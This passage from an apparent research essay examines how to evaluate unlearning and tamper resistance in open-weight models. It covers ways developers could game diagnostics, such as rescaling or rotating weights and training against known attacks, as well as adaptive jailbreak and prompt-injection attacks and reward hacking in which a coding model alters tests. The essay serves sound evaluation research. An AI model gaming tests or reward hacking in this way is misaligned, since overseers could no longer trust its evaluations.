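Researchers measured accuracy while interpolating between the weights of two models. If accuracy stays high throughout, the two models lie in the same region of low loss. If it drops in between, a barrier separates them. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set had a barrier between it and the original. SCRUB, which was easy to reverse, had moved the weights only a little and produced no barrier.

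These measurements can expose unlearning that barely changed the model. However, they do not measure information, and rescaling the weights can change both measurements without changing what the model computes. In the one-weight model with s also treated as a weight, s = 1 and a = 1 give the correct answer, as do s = 0.1 and a = 10. These two versions are about 9 units apart. Halfway between them, s is 0.55 and a is 5.5, so the output is about three times the correct value and the loss rises from 0 to about 2. The measurements therefore show a large distance and a barrier between two equivalent models that both retain all the knowledge.

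### Restoring internal features

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested whether an unlearned image classifier could still use the original model's internal features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. After finding the features specific to the forgotten class, they changed their values in the unlearned model:

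h_new = h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned)

Setting α to 1 would copy the original model's values. Jang and colleagues set it to 10, which pushes the features much further, and then ran the remaining layers as usual. If the model named the forgotten class again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it.

The test does not retrain the classifier, so obstructing training does not affect the result. Most of the 12 methods tested failed. For example, unlearning by training on random labels reduced accuracy on pictures of birds to 0%, but restoring the features at any of three layers raised it to 100%.

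But a model that should have passed also failed. Jang and colleagues took a network pretrained on a much larger image collection and fine-tuned it on the retained classes only. Its accuracy on birds was 0% before the restoration and between 95.7% and 99.6% after it. They conclude that the features had survived from pretraining, which is plausible. But the model saw no pictures labelled as birds during fine-tuning, so it is unclear how its later layers would have learned to connect those features with that label. The strong push from the original model's features may explain part of the recovered accuracy.

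Passing the test is also ambiguous. A method that resets some of the layers stayed at 0% accuracy throughout. It may have deleted the class, or the rebuilt layers may respond differently to the original's features. The result also depends on the layer where features are restored. After one form of gradient ascent, restoring the features of petrol pumps brought accuracy to 1.0% at the eighth layer and 82.0% at the tenth. A developer could exploit the test's dependence on the original features by rotating the activations at one layer and undoing the rotation at the next. In networks that allow this, the outputs would stay the same, but the original features would no longer match the rotated activations.

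### When the diagnostic becomes the target

Siddiqui and colleagues went on to train for the properties that had predicted resistance. One of their methods minimizes

L_retain(θ) − γ‖θ − θ₀‖

which keeps the loss on the retain set low while pushing the weights away from the original, with γ setting the strength of the push. A simpler method adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. A third raises the loss at the midpoint between the two models in order to create a barrier.

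The two methods that increased the weights' distance from the original model resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. The method that trained for a barrier created a larger one than the others, but it resisted relearning less well than the distance methods, and its weights stayed fairly close to the original. The barrier was a useful sign when it appeared as a side effect of thorough unlearning, but a weaker one when training produced it directly.

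Distance was more reliable as a target, perhaps because moving the weights a long way usually overwrites some of the information stored in them. But the objective doesn't rule out moving them by rescaling, and the methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Tran and Woo similarly designed their training to raise the condition number.

Kuo and colleagues' defence, ART, simulates their own training-free attack in each training round and trains the model to withstand it. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 65%, but the success rate of harmful fine-tuning barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.8%. This is what we would expect if ART had blocked one route to the harmful behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. On a smaller model, ART raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 11%.

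*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) targets an internal signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and that some training-free attacks rely on. Before training, a simple linear readout of this signal separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. After training, it scored 0.488. A different linear readout still scored 0.999, so the model continued to represent the distinction. INSEP did not need to erase the distinction, and an attack based on the second readout also failed. But an auditor who used only the first readout would have wrongly concluded that the model could no longer tell the requests apart.

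### One combined score or several pass marks?

If developers can train for any single diagnostic, an obvious response is to combine several. Brugere and colleagues compare defences using the score

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Harm is the average over five attacks. Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The minimum prevents a model from making up for incoherent answers by rarely refusing. Ranking models by harm alone can put a broken model first. For example, latent adversarial training reduced a small Llama model's harm to 0.003, but the model refused more than 85% of harmless requests, and its combined score was below 0.1.

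Brugere and colleagues also searched for better settings for five defences, trying 100 versions of each. The full score took too much computation to calculate every time, so the search maximized a plain average of six measurements, which covered only two of the five attacks. For representation rerouting (RR), the new settings reduced harm from 0.582 to 0.018 under one of those two attacks. Under an attack the search did not use, harm rose from 0.797 with the default settings to 0.824 with the new ones. The improvement did extend to the other two unused attacks.

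The six-part average hid the remaining weakness almost completely. Calculated from the published measurements, it is 0.933 for this version of RR and 0.953 for the best version of INSEP, whose harm never exceeded 0.055 under any of the five attacks. The RR model's full score was 0.763 because that score averages harm over the attacks. Using the worst attack instead would lower it to about 0.16. Across eight models with default settings, RR ranked second among defences when Brugere and colleagues averaged harm and fourth when they used the worst attack.

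Whether a combined score is harder to game than separate pass marks therefore depends on how it combines the results. Suppose each test gives a score qᵢ between 0 and 1. An average lets a high score on one test pay for a low score on another, so a developer can put all the effort into the easiest tests. A minimum does not allow this. Requiring

min(q₁, …, qₘ) ≥ c

is the same as requiring every test to reach c, so a minimum and a set of equal pass marks are the same rule.

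Adding a test can make passing easier if the scores are averaged, but not if each test has its own pass mark, because the model still has to pass all the old tests. For example, a model that scores 0.5 and 0.7 on two tests averages 0.6 and fails a pass mark of 0.65. If the tester adds an easy third test on which the model scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.7 and the model passes.

If each test has its own pass mark, honest developers can fail by chance. A sound model with a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Separate pass marks also offer little protection if a developer can deal with each test separately. Kuo and colleagues combined TAR, which mainly made harmful fine-tuning less successful, with ART, which did so only for the training-free attack. Against the combined model, harmful fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and the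 training-free attack 67%, both lower than against an undefended model. Both attacks still often worked, but stronger versions of the two defences might pass both tests without removing anything.

Tests are most useful in combination when obstruction improves the result on one and worsens it on another. Obstructing all training improves a relearning score but worsens the result of training on unrelated tasks. Damaging the model reduces harmful answers but also coherence. To pass every test without removing the harmful knowledge, a developer would need a narrower form of obstruction, which should be harder to find.

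A combined score cannot account for a test it leaves out, however the results are combined. Brugere and colleagues excluded harmful fine-tuning from their score because they treat it as a separate threat and because results barely differed between defences. After a short fine-tuning attack on a small Llama model, harm was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. INSEP's high combined score is good evidence about the attacks included in the score, but it gives no reason to expect resistance to relearning.

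| Criterion | What it measures | What it exposes | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning unrelated tasks | Whether harmless training still works normally | Obstruction of all training | Obstruction aimed at chosen data | Train for the harmless tasks in the test |
| Elicitation without training | Whether the behaviour appears without retraining | Behaviour hidden behind obstructed training | Behaviour that returns only with retraining | Train against the known attacks |
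| Equal starting accuracy | What an attack recovers from the same visible level of forgetting | Small gains due to a high starting score | Obstruction that leaves the starting score unchanged | Choose a favourable copy of the model |
| Weight distance and mode connectivity | How far unlearning moved the weights | Unlearning that barely changed the model | Large changes that keep the knowledge | Rescale the weights, or train for a barrier |
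| Restoration of internal features | Whether later layers still respond to the original features | Intact features behind obstructed training | Knowledge encoded in a different form | Change how the layers encode features |
| Separate pass marks | Whether the model passes every test | Weaknesses that an average hides | Weaknesses that no test covers | Add a separate defence for each test |

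## How should tests be kept out of reach of the process they judge?

A developer can train a model to do well on any test that is available during development, so the tests that decide whether it passes should be tests nobody used to build, tune or choose it. Holding tests back corrects for scores that are high because of luck or training against particular attacks, but not for obstruction that works against every attack in the test.

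### Selection as a statistical problem

Suppose a developer makes many versions of a model and releases the one with the best relearning score. How much of that score comes from removal? The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A version's score on attack i, measured from the average version, is

Xᵢ = R + C + Sᵢ

R is removal, C is obstruction that slows every attack, and Sᵢ is obstruction that slows only attack i. All are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 4 and 5. If the tester averages m attacks, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 + 5/m. With independent normal quantities, each one's expected share of a high total equals its share of the variance, so the share that comes from removal is

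1 / (5 + 5/m)

| Attacks averaged | Share of a high score that comes from removal |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Nine of the same kind | 18% |
| Any number of the same kind | always below 20% |
| One of each of two kinds | 18.2% |
| Many of each of two kinds | up to 33% |

Adding more attacks of the same kind soon stops helping, because averaging cancels the obstruction specific to each attack but doesn't reduce C. In the last two rows, the tester adds attacks that C doesn't affect. These share a different obstruction, also with a variance of 4. One attack of each kind does slightly better than nine of the same kind. Elicitation without training is a good candidate for the second kind.

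In the model, if the developer picks the best of 20 versions using one attack, the chosen version should score about 5.9 on average. Of this, 0.6 comes from removal, 2.4 from shared obstruction and 2.9 from obstruction of that one attack. The expected score falls by half on a new attack of the same kind.

Real selection is probably worse than this. The model treats versions as random draws, but a developer who trains for slow relearning favors whatever method of slowing it is easiest. If that raised the variance of C from 4 to 49, removal would account for less than 2% of a high score on one attack. The normal distribution is also an optimistic assumption, because it makes very large amounts of obstruction rare, while the delay in the one-weight model has no limit.

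### How tests leak

A test leaks when its results, or its contents, influence a model that it later judges. This can easily happen without any dishonesty.

Tests can come within reach of the process they judge when attacks are added to the collection after they succeed, as happened with TAR. This makes the collection harder to withstand, which is useful during development, but an attack the developers have since patched no longer provides independent evidence. Tamirisa and colleagues also suggest measuring progress by the number and strength of existing attacks a defence can withstand, which would make the whole collection a target.

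Software can also leak information about the test into training, as it did when TAR's training and test attacks used the same data orders. The correction may have created another leak. With new orders, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in all five runs, then began to vary between runs. The revised tests mostly ran for 500 steps. Narrowing the claim to what had held up was right, but a step budget chosen after seeing the loss curves isn't an independent test of them.

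Tuning settings on the test is a third source of leakage. When a developer compares several learning rates, loss weights or stopping points on the test and keeps the best, the test becomes part of training. Hossain and colleagues did this deliberately when they retuned Booster against one weak attack.

Repeated submission has the same effect even if the developer never sees the attacks. Suppose a useless defence has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The chance is the same if 20 groups submit one version each, and readers may hear only about the version that passed.

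Finally, publishing a test lets every later developer train for it. This can happen even to a list of warning signs, as in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described five signs that a defence works only by spoiling the attacker's gradients, and warned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers still came to use the five signs as a sufficient test.

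### Three sets of attacks

Machine learning has a standard remedy for leakage, which is to divide the data into three parts. The same division works for attacks.

| Set | What the developer may do with it | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training attacks | Simulate them while training the model | The training did what it was meant to do |
| Development attacks | Compare versions, choose settings and decide when to stop | The defence extends somewhat beyond its training attacks |
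| Sealed final attacks | Nothing until the model is finished, then one run of the whole set | The defence extends to attacks that played no part in making it |

Attacks of the same kind should go in the same set. Most of TAR's test attacks were variations on one approach, so if a tester had split them at random into three sets, the sealed set would have been mostly near copies of attacks the developer had already used. It would be better to reserve whole categories for the sealed set, such as a family of optimizers, a source of retraining text and a format for the questions.

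The tester should also fix the scoring before opening the set, including the thresholds, the budgets, the number of seeds, the rule for combining results and the treatment of runs in which the model breaks down. Counting those runs as successes for the defence can put SpecDef ahead of a model that never learned the hazardous material. An outside tester should hold the attacks, because a developer who has seen them may be influenced without intending it.

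If the model fails, its developer may repair it, but the opened set then becomes a development set and the repaired model needs a new sealed set. The tester should publish both results. Sealed sets are hard to replace because, although new seeds and data orders are easy to generate, new kinds of attack are scarce. Those in TamperBench, for example, are all public.

Public frameworks have advantages. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits the leaderboards of earlier robustness research with making results comparable, partly because they excluded defences that were too obscure to evaluate reliably. But TamperBench is a very good development set and a poor final test set, because Hossain and colleagues built it so that the same software can run the attacks and search for defence settings that withstand them.

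### Reporting the worst case

An attacker needs only one success and can discard every failure. If an attack works one time in five, five runs will produce at least one success 67% of the time, yet their mean score can still look safe. Suppose four runs leave a model at 28% on WMDP-Bio and the fifth restores it to 65%. The mean is 35.4%, which is much closer to the score from guessing than to the 65% of the model the attacker would keep.

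Averages across attacks also depend on how many versions of each attack the tester included, as they did for TAR. Averaging within each kind of attack first reduces the problem. If 20 variants of one attack leave the model at 28% and two variants of another restore it to 65%, the simple average is 31.4%, while averaging within each kind first gives 46.5%. The worst case is still 65%. Qi and colleagues recommend that averages account for such clusters and that security claims emphasize the worst case.

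A tester can't learn much about how often an attack succeeds from a few failed runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures in three runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and five in five with a rate as high as 45%. A tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works one time in five, but many published relearning experiments used three.

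A model's worst-case score also depends on the number of attack runs, because the maximum of several noisy results tends to rise as runs are added. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of five points, the best of 40 attacks on a model will be about five points higher, on average, than the best of five attacks on an identical model. The defended model, the undefended model and any reference model should therefore get the same number of runs. A search for the strongest attack can also overfit the questions used to measure success. The tester can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the attack and the other half to score it.

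The attacked model must also remain useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability the model could lose and searched for the most harmful result, fine-tuning reduced one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request and still be of little help. Hossain and colleagues report the worst score within the limit alongside the average over malicious attacks, which gives some idea of how much an attacker would have to search.

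Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst case separately for each test image, and only then averaging. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the images, either one alone leaves its accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to zero. Scoring each item by its worst case suits harmful requests, where an attacker can usually see which retrained model gave a usable answer. It doesn't suit multiple-choice questions about hidden knowledge, because the attacker doesn't know which model is right. If nine models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 92% of four-option questions. For knowledge questions, the worst case should be the score of the best single retrained model.

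### Rules for adaptive attacks

A similar problem arose in research on adversarial examples years before anyone tested open-weight language models for relearning. The attacker changes the input rather than the weights, but usually finds the change by following gradients, so a defence can look strong simply because its gradients are useless. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients, and they are closely related to obstruction. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on them, and new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

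Athalye and colleagues drew several rules from this experience. A developer should state what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, and make a claim specific enough for others to test. The attacker should design the attack after the defence is complete, knowing exactly how the defence works. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker must be free to adapt again. The researchers compare this final attack to evaluating a model on test data.

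Qi and colleagues give the TL-15 rating for safes as an example of a suitably narrow claim. It certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a language model would name the attacker's data, methods and computing budget.

Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence is no more robust just because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Relearning tests always have some budget, so they can't follow this rule exactly, but it does apply to claims about removal.

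One of the five warning signs, an unlimited attack that doesn't always succeed, applies particularly well to relearning. An attacker who can change an image without limit should be able to fool any classifier, so one who sometimes fails must be using a poor attack. Similarly, a working language model should eventually learn almost any text, so a lasting plateau like the one in the early TAR results is a sign that the attack is failing to train the model.

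By 2020, nearly all new defences against adversarial examples came with an adaptive attack by their own developers, compared with about a third in 2018. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences and got past all of them, at least in part. Many developers had reused attacks designed for earlier defences, and others had made mistakes in new ones. In one case the developers seemed to have done everything right, but their attack maximized a quantity that didn't quite match what an attacker needed. Correcting this lowered the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

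Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, much as shrinking s does in the one-weight model. They therefore treat attacks from earlier work as a sanity check and want the main evaluation to use attacks designed for the specific defence. These should be as simple as possible, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

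They also argue that nobody can fully automate this work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies that view. Its tool searched for an attack suited to each of 24 defences. It did clearly better than the standard automated test on ten of them, and about as well or better on the rest. Such a tool could make adaptive testing take less effort, but it can only combine the techniques its designers gave it.

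The most recent restatement of these rules, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), concerns language models. It tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. In a smaller comparison, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

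Three of their recommendations apply directly to relearning tests. Developers shouldn't treat the published attacks as targets, since resisting them is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. They should try to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for others to try. And people should check the results, because the automated classifiers that score harmful answers make mistakes, and developers who search for the highest score will tend to find those mistakes along with the real successes.

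This advice is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three sets of rules and Qi and colleagues' study. The evidence behind it is broader, covering dozens of defences of very different kinds. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, likewise treats tests with non-adaptive attacks as a useful baseline that can overestimate security.

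### What a sealed test cannot do

A sealed test limits what selection can achieve, but it can't reveal a weakness that all its attacks share. In the illustrative model, using sealed attacks of the same kind as the development attack removes from the score any obstruction specific to that one attack. But four fifths of the chosen version's expected score on the sealed attacks comes from obstruction that these attacks share, and a larger sealed set would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

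A strong enough version of SpecDef would have passed a sealed test set of the four optimizers it withstood, but the attack that defeated it made sense only to someone who knew how the defence worked.

No tester can write such an attack in advance, because it depends on a defence that doesn't exist yet. The final evaluation therefore needs a second stage, in which outside attackers receive the finished weights and a full description of the method. The tester can still set the attackers' budget, time limit and criteria for success beforehand, and commit to publishing the outcome. The attackers' skill is harder to control. If they fail, the defence may be sound or they may have missed something, and Nasr and colleagues accept that such an evaluation can never prove robustness.

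It is also uncertain who will do this work. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that outsiders had broken more than 50 published defences against adversarial examples, but predicts that this is unlikely to happen again with language models because attacks on them take so many more resources. Later work has partly contradicted this prediction. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences within the year, and Hossain and colleagues tested dozens of defended and undefended models in 2026. But Nasr's group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have far more computing power than most outsiders.

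This matters more once a pass has official weight. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and warns that a certificate based on a flawed test may be invalid. With open weights, attackers can also keep adapting after the tester issues the certificate. A certificate should therefore list the test date and the attacks used, and the tester should be able to withdraw it when a new attack succeeds.

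## When is slow relearning worth having without removal?

Slow relearning is worth having when a developer wants to make retraining harder and claims nothing more. The delay is then the goal, so a model that achieves it by obstructing retraining still passes the test. A Goodhart effect is still possible, because testers usually count training steps, while the value of a delay depends on the resources the person retraining the model must spend on those steps.

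### Accidents and attacks

Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. The first concerns ordinary users who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose and may remove its safeguards by accident, while the second concerns any adversary who wants to remove them. Qi and colleagues count protection against accidents as progress, provided the developer makes clear that the protection goes no further.

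In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues separate a "safety regime" without adversaries from a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. They add that a developer may want resistance in the safety regime to show responsibility and avoid liability.

The case for obstruction is strongest when safeguards might be lost by accident. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its customer emails will probably use a standard training program with ordinary settings. It has no reason to rescale the weights first or search for settings that break the safeguards, so adaptive attacks matter much less, and an average over typical training runs is a sensible measure. The delay only has to outlast the company's own training. CRL failed against malicious fine-tuning in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, but it did give some protection against accidental loss.

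The model must still be able to learn the company's task, which rules out SpecDef. A defence that resists harmful data may still fail to protect against accidents, as RepNoise did on harmless examples. Testing a defence against accidents therefore requires measuring both how often refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning and how well the model learns the new task.

### What delay costs an attacker

The best argument for using obstruction against attackers is that any safeguard in the weights only delays them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can therefore hope only to make harmful fine-tuning difficult enough. Removal has the same limit, since an attacker can teach hazardous biology to a model that never knew any. On this view,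 removal and obstruction both add to the work an attacker must do, and the developer should choose whichever adds more.

They raise different parts of the price, however. A rough breakdown is

cost of attack = N · s · c + D + E

where N is the number of runs, including failed ones, s is the number of steps per run, c is the price of a step, D is the cost of the data and E is the cost of the expertise. Removal mainly raises D, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Obstruction raises N, s or E, and an attacker who finds a way around it can cancel most of the increase. A hitting time measures only s.

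Fine-tuning steps are also cheap. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack costs $30, an obstruction that multiplies the number of steps by a hundred raises the cost to $3,000, which would discourage a casual user but not a funded group. The advantage of removal is uncertain too, because Casper and colleagues don't know whether having to obtain the data would hold attackers back much. For SpecDef, where an informed attacker's cost grows only linearly, Rosati and colleagues conclude that even requiring a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money.

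Attackers can also share the cost of an attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of actor: ordinary users who rely on published tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources comparable to a model developer's. Ordinary users don't have to strip the safeguards themselves, because a more capable group can do it once and publish the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If a thousand people want the modified model, a $3,000 attack costs $3 per person. An obstacle that stops 999 out of a thousand attackers can still fail if the last one uploads a working copy.

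The comparison with a safe rated to withstand burglars for 15 minutes is weaker when attackers can download the model's weights. A burglar may have little time before someone arrives, but an attacker with the weights can work on them in private for months.

Delay is more useful when someone can intervene. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning, in which users train a model on the provider's computers and the provider keeps the weights. The provider can monitor the training and revoke a user's access. If an attack takes thousands of steps instead of dozens, the provider has more time to notice it. Users also can't get around the obstruction by rescaling the weights before training.

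### Setting bounds on the claim

Qi and colleagues want developers to state which modifications a defence is designed to resist and which they have tested it against. For a claim about delay, this means specifying the attacker, the tools, the budget and what counts as a successful attack. Earlier results show that a claim can mislead if it omits any of these.

| Part of the claim | What to specify | A case where it mattered |
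|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, resources and knowledge of the defence | SpecDef withstood four optimizers but not an attacker who knew how it worked |
| Tools | Types of fine-tuning and data, and whether the attacker may edit, prune or merge models | TAR did not withstand training a small set of added weights |
| Budget | Total computing, money and time over all runs | Some attacks on TAR failed once but succeeded within five runs |
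| Success | The score to reach and how much general ability must remain | SpecDef tests counted a broken model as a win for the defence |

A claim of resistance to relearning can legitimately exclude some attacks. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers with the resources to train a new model from scratch or distil an existing one. Qi and colleagues argue that TAR's weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a security failure if the attacker may use that method. If the developer had excluded the method in advance, the claim of resistance could still be true, but it would be less useful because the method needs little compute and is widely available.

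To take an invented example, a bounded claim might be that an attacker who knows the defence and uses any published fine-tuning method has less than a 5% chance of raising the model's score above 50% on held-out biology questions while preserving 90% of its general ability. The attacker's budget would be 1,000 hours of processor time, including failed runs. Testers could prove such a claim wrong. To support the 5% figure with the usual 95% confidence, they would need 59 independent attempts, each with the full budget, and no successes. The result would still apply only to attackers like those in the test, and a cleverer attacker could have a much higher chance of success.

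This claim can be true even if the knowledge remains in the model, so a developer could honestly support it by obstructing relearning. The developer would mislead people only by presenting the result as evidence that the knowledge was removed.

### How developers decide whether to release weights

In recent decisions about open-weight models, developers have used adversarial fine-tuning mainly to find out what a model could do without its safeguards, rather than to require that it resist fine-tuning. A model whose refusals disappear in ten steps can pass such a test if it has no especially dangerous knowledge.

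OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. The comparison showed how much the release might add to what people could already download.

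Thinking Machines followed similar reasoning with Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released the model's weights in July 2026 with a focus on customization. The company assumed that users could remove the refusals, so it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to weapons and cyberattacks. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models, and Thinking Machines concluded, without relying on slow relearning, that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

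Public bodies and outside researchers recommend testing models under deliberate tampering. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* called worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release. It also reported that a few dozen training examples could undo current tamper-resistant training within minutes. Casper and colleagues consider tampering tests necessary and recommend that they cover methods such as pruning, model merging and quantization as well as fine-tuning. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

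Tse and colleagues come closest to making resistance a condition of release. Their framework, which the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published in November 2026, treats adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary test and sorts models into three zones. A model qualifies for full release only if the risk is acceptable from both the original and any version that someone might maliciously fine-tune. A model in the middle zone gets restricted or staged release, and one that crosses a red line is not released. They argue that the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training, but they don't set a minimum number of steps it must survive. They also want developers to treat these risk estimates as more uncertain than those for closed models, because tests can overstate how long safeguards last.

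Few developers seem to have followed such advice. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025 and several image and video generators. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tampering tests, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance, though some developers may have done this work without publishing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

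Obstruction can make a capability test misleading. Suppose a developer adds obstruction to a model, then fine-tunes it to estimate its worst-case capability. If the obstruction defeats the developer's fine-tuning attack, the estimate will be too low for anyone with a better attack. The developer should therefore also test the model as it was before the obstruction, since a skilled attacker may be able to restore that version. With SpecDef, this would mean testing the ELM model without the extra layers.

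The developer can still report the delay, but as separate evidence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists malicious fine-tuning results and safeguard friction as separate items for a release committee to consider, and its main analysis assumes that sophisticated actors can remove the default safeguards. The committee could then count friction in favour of releasing a model whose worst-case capability is already acceptable, but could not use it to justify releasing a dangerous one.

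When developers compare a new model with existing ones, each release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate even when every release looks acceptable. A developer who relies on this comparison also needs a fixed limit on capability.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards it. A coding model rewarded for passing tests, for example, may learn to alter the tests. The developer can train it to stop, but later reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, may bring the hacking back. Rosati and colleagues suggest that resistance to training could help protect against this kind of behaviour, but did not test the idea.

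This looks like a good use for delay because there is no outside attacker, and the developer chooses the optimizer and can watch the training. But the obstruction would have to be more selective than SpecDef's, slowing the return of hacking while still letting the model learn to program.

Relearning speed is harder to interpret for a tendency such as reward hacking than for a fact. A fact such as a date contains information that a model can lose, but a tendency to hack may contain very little, because the model needs only general programming skill and a preference for one way of earning the reward over another. Developers can't remove the programming skill, and a model that never hacked may learn the preference quickly. Casper and colleagues, reviewing work on data filtering, see a similar difference between filtering out whole areas of science, which can make safeguards more durable, and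 filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, which doesn't.

A simple model shows how this affects the measurement. Suppose a model hacks with probability p on each attempt, and only hacking earns a reward. Let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a single adjustable number. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward with step size η, each step raises z by

ηp(1 − p)

If a tester instead fine-tunes the model on written examples of hacking, each step raises z by

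η(1 − p)

The extra factor p appears because reinforcement learning can only reward hacks that the model tries. The table shows the approximate number of steps until the model hacks half the time, with η = 0.1.

| Starting chance of hacking | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 steps | 31 steps |
| 1% | 1,080 steps | 56 steps |
| 0.1% | 10,130 steps | 79 steps |

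When a model starts out less likely to hack, hacking takes much longer to return under reinforcement learning, but only slightly longer under fine-tuning on examples. A relearning test that used written examples could therefore badly underestimate how well the corrective training would hold up under reinforcement learning. An optimizer such as Adam, which enlarges small gradients, would reduce the difference between the two methods.

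Relearning more slowly than a reference model also means something different for reward hacking than for a forgotten fact, where it would suggest obstruction. Suppose a reference model that never trained on flawed rewards hacks 1% of the time, and corrective training has brought another model down to 0.1%. Under reinforcement learning, the corrected model takes more than nine times as long to start hacking regularly. The delay means only that it tries hacking less often, which was the purpose of the correction.

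Even so, a delay may not last through a long training run. If the chance of hacking is one in 100,000, a million attempts will produce about ten hacks, and each one earns a reward unless the developer has fixed the flaw. The delay helps if it outlasts the training or gives the developer time to notice the first hacks and repair the reward. It doesn't help with hacks that nobody detects. Corrective training might teach the model to avoid only the hacks the developer can recognize, and the measured rate of hacking would then stay low while other hacks continued.

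No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly reward hacking returns after corrective training. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on harmful requests. In one, Rosati and colleagues used a model with 360 million weights that gave no answer to harmful questions. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning undid this safeguard and raised the harmfulness score above 70%. A learned refusal can therefore be very fragile, but the training used examples of harmful answers, so the result is only weak evidence of how long hacking would take to return through rewards.

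A direct experiment would compare a model that had learned to hack and then received corrective training with one that had never hacked. Experimenters would train both on the same flawed rewards, with several seeds, and record how often each hacked. They could also adapt Deeb and Roger's test by letting the models practise one type of hack and checking whether others appeared. If both models started at the same rate of hacking but the corrected one took up the other types sooner, it would probably have kept a general tendency to exploit rewards.
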